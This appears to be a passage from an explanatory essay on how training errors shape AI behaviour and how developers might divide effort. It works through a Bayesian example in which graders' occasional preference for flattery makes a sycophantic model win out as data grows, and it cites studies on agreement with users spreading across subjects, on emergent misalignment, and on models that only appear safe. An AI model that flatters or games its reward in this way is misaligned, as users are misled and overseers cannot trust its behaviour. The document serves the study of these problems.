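Systematic errors in the reward can make more data harmful. The idealized Bayesian learner weighs each solution's loss against its complexity. Suppose graders wrongly prefer flattery in 1 of every 1,000 comparisons, and a flattering model's loss on each of those is 1 lower than an honest model's. The flattering model is otherwise just as accurate, but it is more complex, with a learning coefficient 5 higher. After 10,000 comparisons, flattery has reduced the total loss by 10 but added a complexity penalty of about 5 × log(10,000)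 ≈ 46, so the honest model is far more probable. After 100,000, the reduction is 100 and the added penalty is only about 58, so the flattering model is far more probable. Correcting the wrong labels would remove the flattering model's loss advantage, whereas collecting more labels with the same error would increase it.

This view needs only the selection explanation. It implies that developers have to reward good behaviour accurately across many kinds of situation and can't rely on a more capable model to fill the gaps as they intend.

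Beren Millidge has argued that alignment is likely to generalize further than capabilities. Judging whether an outcome is good is often easier than achieving it, just as people can recognise a good meal they could not cook. Language models also learn about human values during pretraining, because human writing contains so much about them. Later training may only have to connect this knowledge to the model's behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a model might then understand what people want but lack the skill to achieve it.

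Millidge's view is also about selection, but it is more optimistic about what training favours. If it is right, a modest amount of good data could improve behaviour widely. Jagadeesh and colleagues' run on health conversations partly supports this. But a model can know what people value without acting on it, and emergent misalignment shows that bad behaviour can spread just as widely.

Azarbal and colleagues' Gemma experiment supports the more pessimistic view, because the habit of agreeing with the user spread to other subjects more easily than the habit of correcting mistakes. But the experiment used one small model, and good behaviour spread further in OpenAI's experiment, so neither view yet holds as a general rule.

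### Dividing effort while the cause is unknown

A developer can start with the quickest remedy that has a fair chance of working and decide in advance when to move on. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that new data could produce the combination of capability and safety. A data project takes one month and has a 60% chance of success if new data can produce the combination and no chance if it can't, which makes its overall chance 42%. Developing a new training method takes five months and has a 30% chance of success in either case, or about 6% per month.

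The first data project has a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of success, so it is the better place to start. If it fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that new data could work from 70% to

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 48%

After four failures, the probability is about 6%. A fifth data project would have about a 3% chance of success, so the developer should now work on the new method.

This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently. Four versions of the same refusal examples may share a flaw, in which case their failures would be much weaker evidence that other data would fail too. The developer should also spend part of the budget on the five tests described earlier, starting with an attempt to construct the combination.

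Better testing helps under both explanations. If better data can produce a model that is both capable and safe, broad tests can confirm that it has. If better data can't, the same tests help prevent the release of a model that only appears safe. Developers can also reuse these tests whichever remedy they try next.

Restricting an agent's tools and checking its permissions outside the model also help in both cases. These measures limit harm while developers improve training, and they remain useful if no improvement works. Filtering specialised dangerous knowledge makes misuse harder whether or not the model's ordinary behaviour can be made safe.

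Slower development could also help. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for it in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that opponents think the risks are overstated and that restrictions could allow China to move ahead. If current methods can reach safe and capable systems but don't select them, developers could use the extra time to improve their data and tests. If current methods can't reach such systems, developers would need the time to find new ones. In either case, repeating the same training during the delay would achieve little.
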